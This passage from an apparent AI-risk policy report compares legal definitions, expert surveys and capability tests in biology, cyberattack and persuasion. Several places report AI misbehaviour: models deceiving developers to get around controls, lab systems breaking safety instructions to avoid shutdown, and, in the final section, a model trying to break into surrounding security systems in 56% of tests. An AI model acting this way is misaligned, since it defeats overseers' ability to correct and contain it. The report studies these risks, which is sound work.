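California's SB 53, enacted on 29 September 2025, does set a number. According to the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to a very harmful incident. The incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than 1 billion dollars of damage to property. The model must also have done at least one of the following:

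- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or done something without such oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

An accident that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody could therefore count as a catastrophe in California. Saeri and colleagues' threshold for deaths is about 20,000 times as high, and their financial threshold is 100 times as high. Most events just above California's thresholds would not count as extreme risks under their definition.

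The figure of 50 also changed while the bill was before the legislature. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes an earlier version that required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. A later California State Assembly committee analysis gives the figure as 50, with the financial threshold still at $1 billion. Legislators halved only the casualty threshold, which suggests that they were deciding how many cases the law should cover rather than estimating where catastrophe begins.

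A low threshold makes sense for a law that mainly requires disclosure. Developers of frontier models with annual revenue above 500 million dollars must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. Every frontier developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Even if no one is hurt, developers must report when a model deceives them to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Such reports could alert officials to a near miss before a disaster happens.

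California's list of routes leaves a large gap in cybersecurity. If a criminal gang used a frontier model to plan an attack and directed it throughout, the model would have acted under human oversight. The attack would then fall outside the definition unless the model also evaded somebody's control, even if it shut down every hospital in the state. The EU's code covers such an attack because it applies when a model makes the attacker's work easier. California also omits mass manipulation, so an AI campaign that discredited an election would not count, even if it damaged democracy for decades.

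The law also lets a developer leave out the risk from information that anyone can already find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, so it counts only the additional help the model gives, known as uplift. The definition also excludes any lawful activity of the federal government.

Legal texts also differ in how likely a disaster must be. The California legislature wrote only that "there is concern" that advanced systems could have dangerous capabilities, and chose to cover risks that are foreseeable and material. New York's RAISE Act had a narrower standard while it was still a bill. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's actions. Suppose a company believes there is a 2% chance that its model will help someone kill 1,000 people. That risk is foreseeable, and most people would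 call it material, but a lawyer would struggle to call the deaths probable. Since the worst disasters are usually unlikely in any one year, a law that covers only probable harms may miss the risks with the highest expected harm.

From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change how the law defines a frontier model and the companies it covers. A frontier model is currently one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU's figure. The annual review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so the threshold of 50 people will stay in place unless legislators change it.

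### Two assessments by scientists

Scientists who advise governments can discuss dangers that no regulator has the power to control. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, the review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, has sections on eight risks. Bengio and colleagues group them by cause:

- Malicious use: criminal use of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
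- Malfunctions: unreliable systems and loss of control.
- Systemic risks: effects on the labour market and on human autonomy.

These categories do not indicate priority, and Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations. Their 2025 edition included bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but they deliberately limited the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The omission of bias is therefore not a finding that it matters less.

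Their certainty varies by risk. They describe criminal use of AI-generated content as well documented, although systematic data on how common and how severe it is are scarce. They have growing evidence that AI is being used in real cyberattacks, much of it from AI companies' own security analyses. Other risks are more uncertain but could be severe. They also think AI progress could plausibly slow, continue at its recent pace or speed up dramatically before 2030.

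The United Nations published a broader assessment, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026), on 1 July 2026. Forty scientists and other experts, serving in a personal capacity, wrote it for a panel that the General Assembly set up in 2025 to describe the evidence without prescribing policy. The report covers AI's benefits as well as its dangers, and discusses child abuse material, minority languages and food security alongside loss of control. It presents a selection of the most pressing matters without ranking them. The United Nations plans a comprehensive report for 2027.

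The panel's strongest warnings concern AI agents, systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision. It says the risk of losing control of agents "grows significantly" as people give them more freedom. No reliable methods of keeping control exist yet, and nobody can scientifically guarantee that an agent will follow instructions. The panel also cites laboratory cases in which systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. These are good reasons for research and caution, but a government cannot infer from the lack of a guarantee how likely a disaster is, and the panel gives no probability.

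The panel is more hesitant about biological weapons. Studies show that AI is steadily lowering the expertise needed to develop and use engineered pathogens, but the panel says evidence is lacking on how large the danger is and under what conditions it could lead to a deliberate pandemic. The EU and California both list such weapons despite these gaps, so their agreement does not mean that scientists are certain about the risk.

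The panel's members describe three harms from manipulation: people gradually lose the ability to tell truth from falsehood, liars dismiss real recordings as fakes, and automated accounts simulate public agreement. They cite Romania, where the Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election, but add that the decision is still in legal dispute, partly over the role of online platforms. Experiments show that chatbots can change what individuals think, but in the panel's view, how such conversations add up to the breakdown of a society's institutions remains poorly understood.

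The two assessments are not independent. Bengio chaired the first and co-chairs the UN panel, at least two of his senior advisers also sit on that panel, and the panel repeatedly cites his review. The second assessment's description of an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, for example, largely repeats the first's. Their agreement on loss of control is therefore weaker support than agreement between two separate groups would be.

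### Where the lists agree

The table compares the six candidate risks, with job loss added because many governments worry about it.

| Risk | EU code | California's SB 53 | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Always assessed | Named | Own section | Covered, with a large evidence gap |
| Cyberattack | Always assessed | Named if no person oversees the attack | Own section | Covered in detail |
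| Loss of control | Always assessed | Named | Own section | Covered in detail |
| Mass manipulation | Always assessed | Not named | Own section | Covered in detail |
| Concentration of power | An example to consider | Not named | No section of its own | Covered |
| Military and nuclear decisions | Not named | Not named; lawful federal activity excluded | No section of its own | Outside its mandate |
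| Job loss | Not named, though "economic security" is an example | Not named | Own section | Covered, without a clear conclusion |

Agreement on the first three risks makes cooperation easier. Officials in Brussels and Sacramento could compare a company's tests of whether its AI models help with bioweapons, without first arguing over whether AI policy should cover the subject. But the texts come from a small part of the world. The United Nations panel cites an estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in major discussions of AI governance. It also considers those poorer regions disproportionately exposed to misuse because they have fewer resources to cope with it.

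The lists also give little guidance on how much government action would reduce each risk. The UN panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to voluntary codes, and found that their real-world effects are rarely measured. A government can learn from these texts that other authorities worry about cyberattack, but not whether publishing a safety plan reduces the danger more than putting the same effort into protecting hospital networks.

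### What most of them leave out

Only the UN panel's report clearly lists concentration of power as a risk. According to the panel, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China had 15%. Private companies produced 91% of notable models that year. The panel warns that such concentration could enable "authoritarian capture" and weaken democratic accountability. The figures are good evidence of who owns the means of building AI, but they do not show how likely an owner is to use those means against a democracy.

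California's SB 53 omits this risk partly because it regulates developers and measures harm by injuries and property damage. A ruler could use obedient AI systems to escape the courts without causing much of either. The EU's code relies on companies examining their own models, which reveals little about structural risks such as this one. Still, the omission is some evidence that the danger is neglected.

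Both scientific assessments include job loss, but neither set of rules does. The UN panel reports a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs or wages. The panel draws no clear conclusion about the labour market. Forecasts differ even more. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply and workers' share of national income drops from around 60% towards zero. Ordinary unemployment is not an extreme risk, and governments already have tax and welfare systems for it, though these would be under great strain if most income stopped going to workers.

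Military AI is the subject these texts most consistently leave out, and two of them do so deliberately. California excludes lawful federal activity, which would include lawful operations by the US armed forces. The General Assembly limited the UN panel to the non-military domain, so its members do not discuss autonomous weapons. They apply the same limit to chemical and biological weapons, so their cautious findings about engineered pathogens cover private groups but not what an army might do with the same models.

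## What surveys of experts, forecasters and the public find

The official lists contain no probabilities, so researchers have asked specialists in AI risk, AI researchers in general, experienced forecasters and members of the public for their judgement. The answers differ enormously, partly because the researchers asked different questions.

### How the Delphi study worked

The most detailed ranking comes from Saeri and colleagues, who work mainly at the University of Queensland and the MIT FutureTech research group. They questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and published the ranking in June 2026.

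The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times without seeing one another's names. After each round, the organisers show everyone the group's answers and reasons, and the experts may then change their own. Anonymity makes people less likely to defer to a famous colleague, and repetition helps clear up disagreements caused by misreading a question. In this study, the experts saw charts of earlier ratings, unsigned comments, and AI-assisted summaries of those comments. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

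The organisers invited 826 people from their own list of specialists or on a participant's recommendation, and 163 of them completed the survey. They found others through professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Every participant needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk and governance. Among those who gave a region, 79% were from Europe or North America and two were from Africa. Nine participants worked for frontier AI companies. Experts rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise, so each estimate is based on between 34 and 163 responses.

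For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. The third level, "substantial", covered 1 to 99 deaths, and the fourth, "severe", covered up to 1 million. The top level, "catastrophic", began at 1 million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, but it also included a total surveillance state, worldwide democratic collapse or a power failure across several countries. According to MIT FutureTech, experts who expected several kinds of harm from one risk had to rate it by the most severe. A 20% chance of catastrophe can therefore include outcomes with fewer than a million deaths.

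The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations continue what they already do and add no new protections against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues kept the second description short to avoid anchoring people on particular figures. They acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies.

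### What the experts estimated

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Five risks stayed above 10% even with pragmatic mitigations. The table shows those five and three others that matter for the ranking. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals, which indicate how much an average might vary with a different sample of similar experts.

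| Risk | Experts | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 125 | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |
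| Environmental harm | 34 | Above 10% | 12% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 66 | Above 10% | 11% |

The intervals for the first three risks overlap so much that their order means little. Saeri and colleagues also ranked the risks by average severity on the five-point scale. The top five scored between 3.44 and 3.49: dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. A minister could reasonably treat these five as a group, but could not conclude from the scores that the first deserves more money than the fifth.

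"Competitive dynamics", a race in which companies or states release unsafe systems to get ahead, differs from the other entries because its harm would come through another risk on the list. Peter Slattery, one of the study's lead researchers, calls it "an instrumental risk that creates other risks" in an interview with Burnham, in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. The experts thought that mitigation would cut its chance of causing a catastrophe by more than half, the largest proportional fall among the risks with published figures. For concentration of power, they thought the chance would fall by only about two-fifths. One expert called concentration of power "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that build AI are often the best placed to profit from it.

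These differences are only weak evidence about which risks a government could reduce most. The experts didn't rate specific policies, so a large fall could reflect either confidence in new laws or an assumption that work is already under way.

Environmental harm is the most surprising risk to remain above 10%. Only 34 experts rated it, the fewest for any risk, and the comment Saeri and colleagues quote is about the energy and resources large models consume. On the study's scale, catastrophic environmental damage means devastation across a continent. Data centres seem unlikely to cause that by 2030, so some experts may have been thinking of 100 billion dollars in costs instead.

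In a separate question, experts of every speciality chose the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of them, followed by concentration of power (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Each risk would have received 12.5% if the experts had chosen three of the 24 at random, so the leading risks drew about twice as many votes as expected by chance. Still, about three-quarters of the experts did not choose even the most popular risk.

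### Where loss of control ranks

Of the 24 categories, the closest to loss of control, though not an exact match, is "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", often called misalignment. It ranked outside the top five for average severity. With mitigations, its chance of catastrophe was 9%, just below those of the five risks that stayed above 10%.

Misalignment ranks differently under business as usual. According to the paper, mitigations lowered its estimated chance of catastrophe by 8 percentage points, which puts the original estimate at about 17%. That is close to the estimate for concentration of power and higher than the one for false information, even though false information scored higher on average severity. Average severity counts moderate harm as well as catastrophe, so a risk that would probably do some damage can outrank one that would probably do little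 but could be disastrous. A government most concerned about the worst outcomes should rank risks by the chance of catastrophe, which puts misalignment near the leading risks.

Other categories also include some loss of control. "Dangerous capabilities" covers systems that deceive people or copy themselves without permission, whether a criminal directs them or they act against their developers' wishes. Adding the estimates for dangerous capabilities and misalignment would therefore count some disasters twice, while using only the misalignment estimate would miss some.

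The experts disagreed about misalignment more fundamentally than about most risks. Some wrote that current AI has no goals of its own and that any harm would come from the values people build into it. Others thought a failure was unlikely but could become catastrophic very quickly. Few of them may therefore have put the chance near the average of 17%.

### How much weight the 10% figures can bear

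Saeri and colleagues report averages, and they say that experts diverged sharply on how many points to give to catastrophe. The averages show how worried the group was overall, but a typical member may have been much less worried. For example, if eight experts out of ten put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and the other two put it at 50%, the average is 10.8%.

The choice of experts probably raised the estimates too. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk are likely to be more worried than those who ignore it, and each expert rated the dangers they had chosen to study. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems and add that their experts were specialists in AI risk with no proven record of accurate forecasting.

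The answer format may also have affected the estimates. Someone with no idea how severe a risk was could have split the 100 points evenly, putting 20 on catastrophe. The experts did not simply do this, since an even split would give an average severity of 3 and the leading risks scored almost 3.5. But a box for catastrophe encourages people to put something in it. With mitigations, the average estimated chance of catastrophe was between 5% and about 12% for all 24 risks. Risks as different as engineered weapons and software that works less well for some groups of users are unlikely to have such similar chances of causing a catastrophe.

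The 24 risks include the mistreatment of AI systems that might be able to suffer. The severity scale did not cover harm to AI systems, and several experts wrote that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question. The statement that every risk kept at least a 5% chance of catastrophe still includes this one, so for some risks the 5% may reflect little more than the experts' uncertainty.

Saeri and colleagues describe 10% as a reference level for comparing the risks, and warn that small changes to the scale could move some risks across that level. During a trial with six experts, they raised the financial threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. With the lower threshold, the count of 18 would probably have been higher.

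The 18 estimates also cannot be combined into one overall probability. If they were independent 10% chances, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85%. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) cautions against any such total, because the categories overlap and one disaster could make another more likely.

In June 2026, Vasco Grilo raised a more basic doubt in a comment on Slattery's forum summary, *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026). He asked how much the probabilities would change if the question covered all sources of risk instead of AI alone. If they would barely change, he suggested, AI might not have increased the dangers. People may associate it with every danger because it is becoming part of almost everything.

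The survey asked about harm "from" each risk, which implies that AI must be a cause, but it did not ask how likely the same harm would be in a world without AI. Its estimates therefore cannot show how much danger AI adds. For example, criminals already do enormous damage through cyberattacks, and by 2030 most of them will probably use AI for some of the work. An expert who expected a 100-billion-dollar attack could then attribute it to AI, even if the criminals would have managed without it. This is less of a problem for the misalignment estimates, because misalignment could not happen without AI.

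The estimates could still be useful to a government if they were ten times too high. Saeri and colleagues say their results agree with those of forecasting websites to within a factor of ten, which is loose agreement. Dividing the estimate for weapons and cyberattacks by ten gives about a 2% chance of catastrophe in five years. Neil Thompson, director of MIT FutureTech, says people in nuclear power or aviation would treat a 10% risk as intolerable, and few would be comfortable with 2%.

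### Why another survey found only 3%

In a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, about 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry, which seems to contradict the findings above. The survey came out in March 2026, but the researchers answered it between 20 June and 22 July 2024, more than a year before the Delphi study and shortly before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Their views may have changed since.

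The two groups of respondents also differed. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 randomly chosen researchers who had recently published AI papers, including people who mostly apply AI in other sciences, and reported a response rate of 7.6%. This sample represents the wider field better than a panel of risk specialists does, but most of its members have no special knowledge of weapons or of how institutions fail.

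The wording of the question explains much of the gap. O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" If 100 researchers all believed that AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and a 90% chance of filling elections with lies, and each named the harm that seemed most likely, nobody would mention extinction. A second survey that asked the same people for the probability of extinction would get an average of 5%, and both surveys would accurately reflect their views.

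The researchers answered in their own words, and the team sorted 3,718 of the answers into 51 categories. The largest were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%, and "alignment and control", a separate category, for 4.0%. Together these two would account for up to 7.4% of answers, about as many as jobs, but still well behind malicious use and misuse, which would account for up to 20.5% if combined.

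Researchers disagree about which risk to put first partly because they disagree about how capable AI will become. About half agreed that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual work) was inevitable. Of those who agreed, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not.

The two surveys also used different definitions of disaster. A Delphi panelist could expect a catastrophe from fraud or unemployment without believing that anyone would die. The Delphi study's top severity level includes both a million deaths and an "existential threat to humanity", so the study gives no estimate of the chance of extinction. The two groups are closer on the main dangers than the headline results suggest. The researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues worried most often about malicious use, misinformation and lost jobs,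 and the Delphi panel gave high ratings to risks that closely match each of these.

### What forecasting tournaments add

Few specialists have had their predictions checked, so the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought them together with superforecasters, people who had predicted world events unusually accurately in earlier contests. It asked both groups to estimate the chance of human extinction from several causes by 2100. The median estimate for extinction caused by AI was about 3% among the specialists and about 0.4% among the superforecasters.

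An eightfold difference is large enough to change which risk ranks first by expected deaths, and it is difficult to resolve. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were settled within months or a few years, and that track record may not say much about their ability to forecast an event that has never happened. The specialists understand AI better, but many of them chose the field because they already feared it. Both groups made their estimates before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so the figures are better evidence of how the two kinds of expert differ than of the risk today.

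Forecasts for 2030 are easier to compare with the Delphi study. Saeri and colleagues report that tournament estimates of an AI catastrophe by that year ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Even the highest is about a sixtieth of the Delphi panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. Much of the gap must come from the definition of a catastrophe, because one of the tournaments counted only events that killed about 800 million people, or a tenth of humanity, while the Delphi panel could count a financial loss with no deaths. The rest may reflect the choice of experts. Nobody has asked both groups the same question with the same threshold, so how much of the gap each cause explains is unknown.

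### What the public fears

O'Donovan and colleagues compared the AI researchers' views with a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public. Among the public, 28% said AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 9% of the researchers. More than a third of the public did not believe AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, a view shared by fewer than 1% of the researchers.

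The public and the researchers agreed much more about the harms. When they chose from a list of ways AI could make life worse, both groups put disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime in the top three. The public's fourth concern was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less contact between people. The public is more pessimistic about AI, but its main worries are mostly harms that already happen. Surveys of this kind provide little evidence about extreme risks, because people can choose only from the harms listed and do not have to say how bad each one might become.

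Public concern also comes with support for more regulation. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, which found that the US public and 1,013 AI experts both wanted more regulation. But people who want more regulation may have national laws in mind, and could still object to foreign inspectors in their country's data centres. To measure support for an international agency, a pollster would have to describe its powers and ask about it directly.

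### Whom the experts hold responsible

The Delphi study has a similar gap. Saeri and colleagues asked experts who should deal with each risk, and the experts gave the highest scores to developers of general-purpose AI and to "governance actors". They rated users and the general public as the most vulnerable but much less responsible. "Governance actors" included anyone who makes or enforces laws, regulations or standards, so a high score for that group could reflect support for a national regulator, a technical standards committee or a treaty.

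MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* bases its case for international action on the weakest-link problem, not on its ratings. One country's rules on dangerous capabilities may not protect the world. That reasoning applies less well to inequality and environmental harm, two of the five risks that stayed above 10%, because a country can do a great deal about both through its own taxes and planning rules.

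## What controlled tests show about AI capabilities and behaviour

Researchers have run controlled tests of what AI systems can do in biology, cyberattack and persuasion, and of their tendency to go beyond their instructions. Each test covers only part of the path to a disaster, since nobody can run an experiment that ends in an epidemic or a national power failure.

### A laboratory trial with novices

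A test of uplift needs a comparison group. If a novice completes a laboratory task with a chatbot's help, that is little evidence of uplift unless similar novices without the chatbot do worse.

The largest public trial of this kind took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group could search the internet but not use AI. The other could search the internet and use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

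Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training and a list of supplies, some of them irrelevant, but no instructions for the tasks. The virus in the trial causes no known disease. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks at the core of the process, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3% of the other group, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled all five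 tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

The chat records help explain the small effect. On one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials, an error a novice may not notice. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

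The trial's result is fairly good evidence against a huge effect in mid-2025 but weak evidence against a moderate one, because the trial was too small. Hong and colleagues planned it on the assumption that 18.8% of participants would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and about a 75% chance of detecting a tripling.

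Participants also had an easier job than an attacker would. They did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they completed the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. An attacker would also have to make a dangerous pathogen in quantity, spread it and avoid arrest. But a determined group could spend years on the work or recruit a trained biologist, and the trial gives no estimate of how much AI would help such a group.

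### How the trial fits with developers' warnings

Anthropic has two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known weapons. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the rare expertise needed to create a novel weapon. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment on LessWrong, explains that Anthropic treats several models as having crossed the lower threshold. One is Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, which Anthropic judged to fall short of CB-2.

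The trial's result and Anthropic's first judgement can both be right because they concern different models. The trial used Claude Opus 4 and other models of its generation. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*, Anthropic says Opus 4 could not meaningfully help even a skilled user with dangerous biological research, but its newer models can handle far more complex scientific work. Only another laboratory trial, using 2026 models, could show how much that improvement helps novices do laboratory work.

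Developers also act on a lower standard of proof than scientists do. Those that added protections in 2025 could not rule out that AI would help novices. Hong and colleagues' results do not rule this out either, since their interval includes the possibility that AI could more than double the chance of success at a typical task. A company can reasonably take precautions against an effect that a trial did not detect.

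The judgement on CB-2 depends heavily on a few people. The outside reviewers agree with Anthropic's conclusion, but note that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the main tests and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. They estimate that human participants in one automated test had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model's score may understate its ability. Anthropic let outsiders examine a near-final version of the model for some other dangers, but disclosed no independent check for CB-2.

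Developers can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to the company's safety policy. A government that compares ratings from different years therefore has to check whether the threshold changed.

How much a capable model helps an attacker depends on who can use it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes two versions of one model. The version for general use, Claude Fable 5.1, has extra protections that stop it from doing certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. A developer that published the model's weights could not enforce this distinction.

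### Simulated cyberattacks

Researchers can test cyberattacks more realistically, because a simulated computer network closely resembles a real one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An AI system with access to the network must complete 32 steps to take full control of it. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours.

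AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the first model to finish the whole attack. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It was also the first model to complete a second simulation, which focuses on technology that runs industrial equipment, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

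AISI measures the pace of progress with a larger set of short hacking tasks. Its staff estimate how long each task would take a human expert, then calculate the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length was doubling every 8 months for the best models, which would mean almost threefold growth in a year. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which would mean nearly sixfold growth. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, though AISI says it is unclear whether they mark a new trend or an isolated jump.

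The measure is now close to its limit. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI cannot tell how much longer a task the model could complete. AISI has timed human experts on little more than a third of the tasks and relies on estimates for the rest. To keep the results comparable over time, it also caps how much text a model can process on each task, which makes the models look weaker than they are.

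The simulations are easier than most important targets because they have no staff trying to stop the intruder and do not penalise a model for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them, but cannot say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The UK government similarly says in *When AI leaves the lab* that tests in synthetic environments give a limited understanding of real-world use. To cause a national breakdown, an attacker would also have to disable many organisations at once and keep them from recovering. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them.

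AISI's tests partly support Kapoor and Narayanan's view that restricting access to the best models gives defenders only a few extra months. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models lagged 6 to 10 months behind the frontier on cyber tests. Its later measurements, covering progress up to February 2026, showed a smaller gap, but AISI warns that open-weight models may not match the frontier's more recent jumps as quickly.

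### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, reports tests of the model Astra against harder targets and gives it the company's top cyber rating, "Critical", which no earlier OpenAI model had received. A model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

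Astra scored 100% on an existing test of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate work led by experts, it found unknown flaws in a web browser and an operating system, both well protected, and turned them into working attacks.

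This is stronger evidence of danger than success in a network without defenders, because companies and governments everywhere depend on browsers and operating systems. But OpenAI defined the threshold, ran the assessment and decided that the results amounted to "many" critical systems. The evidence it published concerns common software and does not show that Astra could shut down a power grid, where an attacker also has to understand the physical equipment.

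The rating does impose duties on OpenAI under its *Preparedness Framework*. The company must not release a model rated "High", the level below "Critical", until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a "Critical" model, it must also do this during development, because a dangerous system could cause harm before any customer uses it. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened its protections. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get around its restrictions on cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success.

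### Persuasion experiments

The largest of these studies tested persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI system without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

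The human persuaders ranged from randomly chosen members of the public to world champion debaters. The table shows how many points each group moved people's opinions, compared with the control group, and how many more points AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
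| Professional canvassers | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Most groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the topics. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. No individual persuader in the first two experiments did better than the AI average.

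AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to short messages at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Participants were poor at spotting false claims, which were about as persuasive as true ones. A messaging service could try to reduce the advantage by slowing automated replies, but even the slowed AI matched champion debaters and could talk to thousands of people at once.

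In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect did not last. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues again questioned 2,782 participants from the first three experiments, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When people from the fourth experiment received a new bonus, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

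A shift of 1.9 points in agreement does not mean that 1.9% of voters would change their vote. Participants were also paid to talk with a stranger for a median of 14 minutes, which few voters would do by choice. In a real campaign, the other side would respond, perhaps with its own AI. The experiments did not test whether repeated conversations might make the effect last longer, or how such changes of mind might together lead to the breakdown of institutions, the step that the UN panel considers poorly understood.

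### Unrequested actions and models that recognise tests

To study loss of control, testers must observe what a model does when nobody has told it to misbehave. They often give it a difficult task and leave open a forbidden shortcut. After a serious incident involving its own systems, OpenAI gave models extremely hard or impossible tasks to see whether they would try to break into the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, with OpenAI's usual protections turned off, while Astra never did, according to OpenAI.

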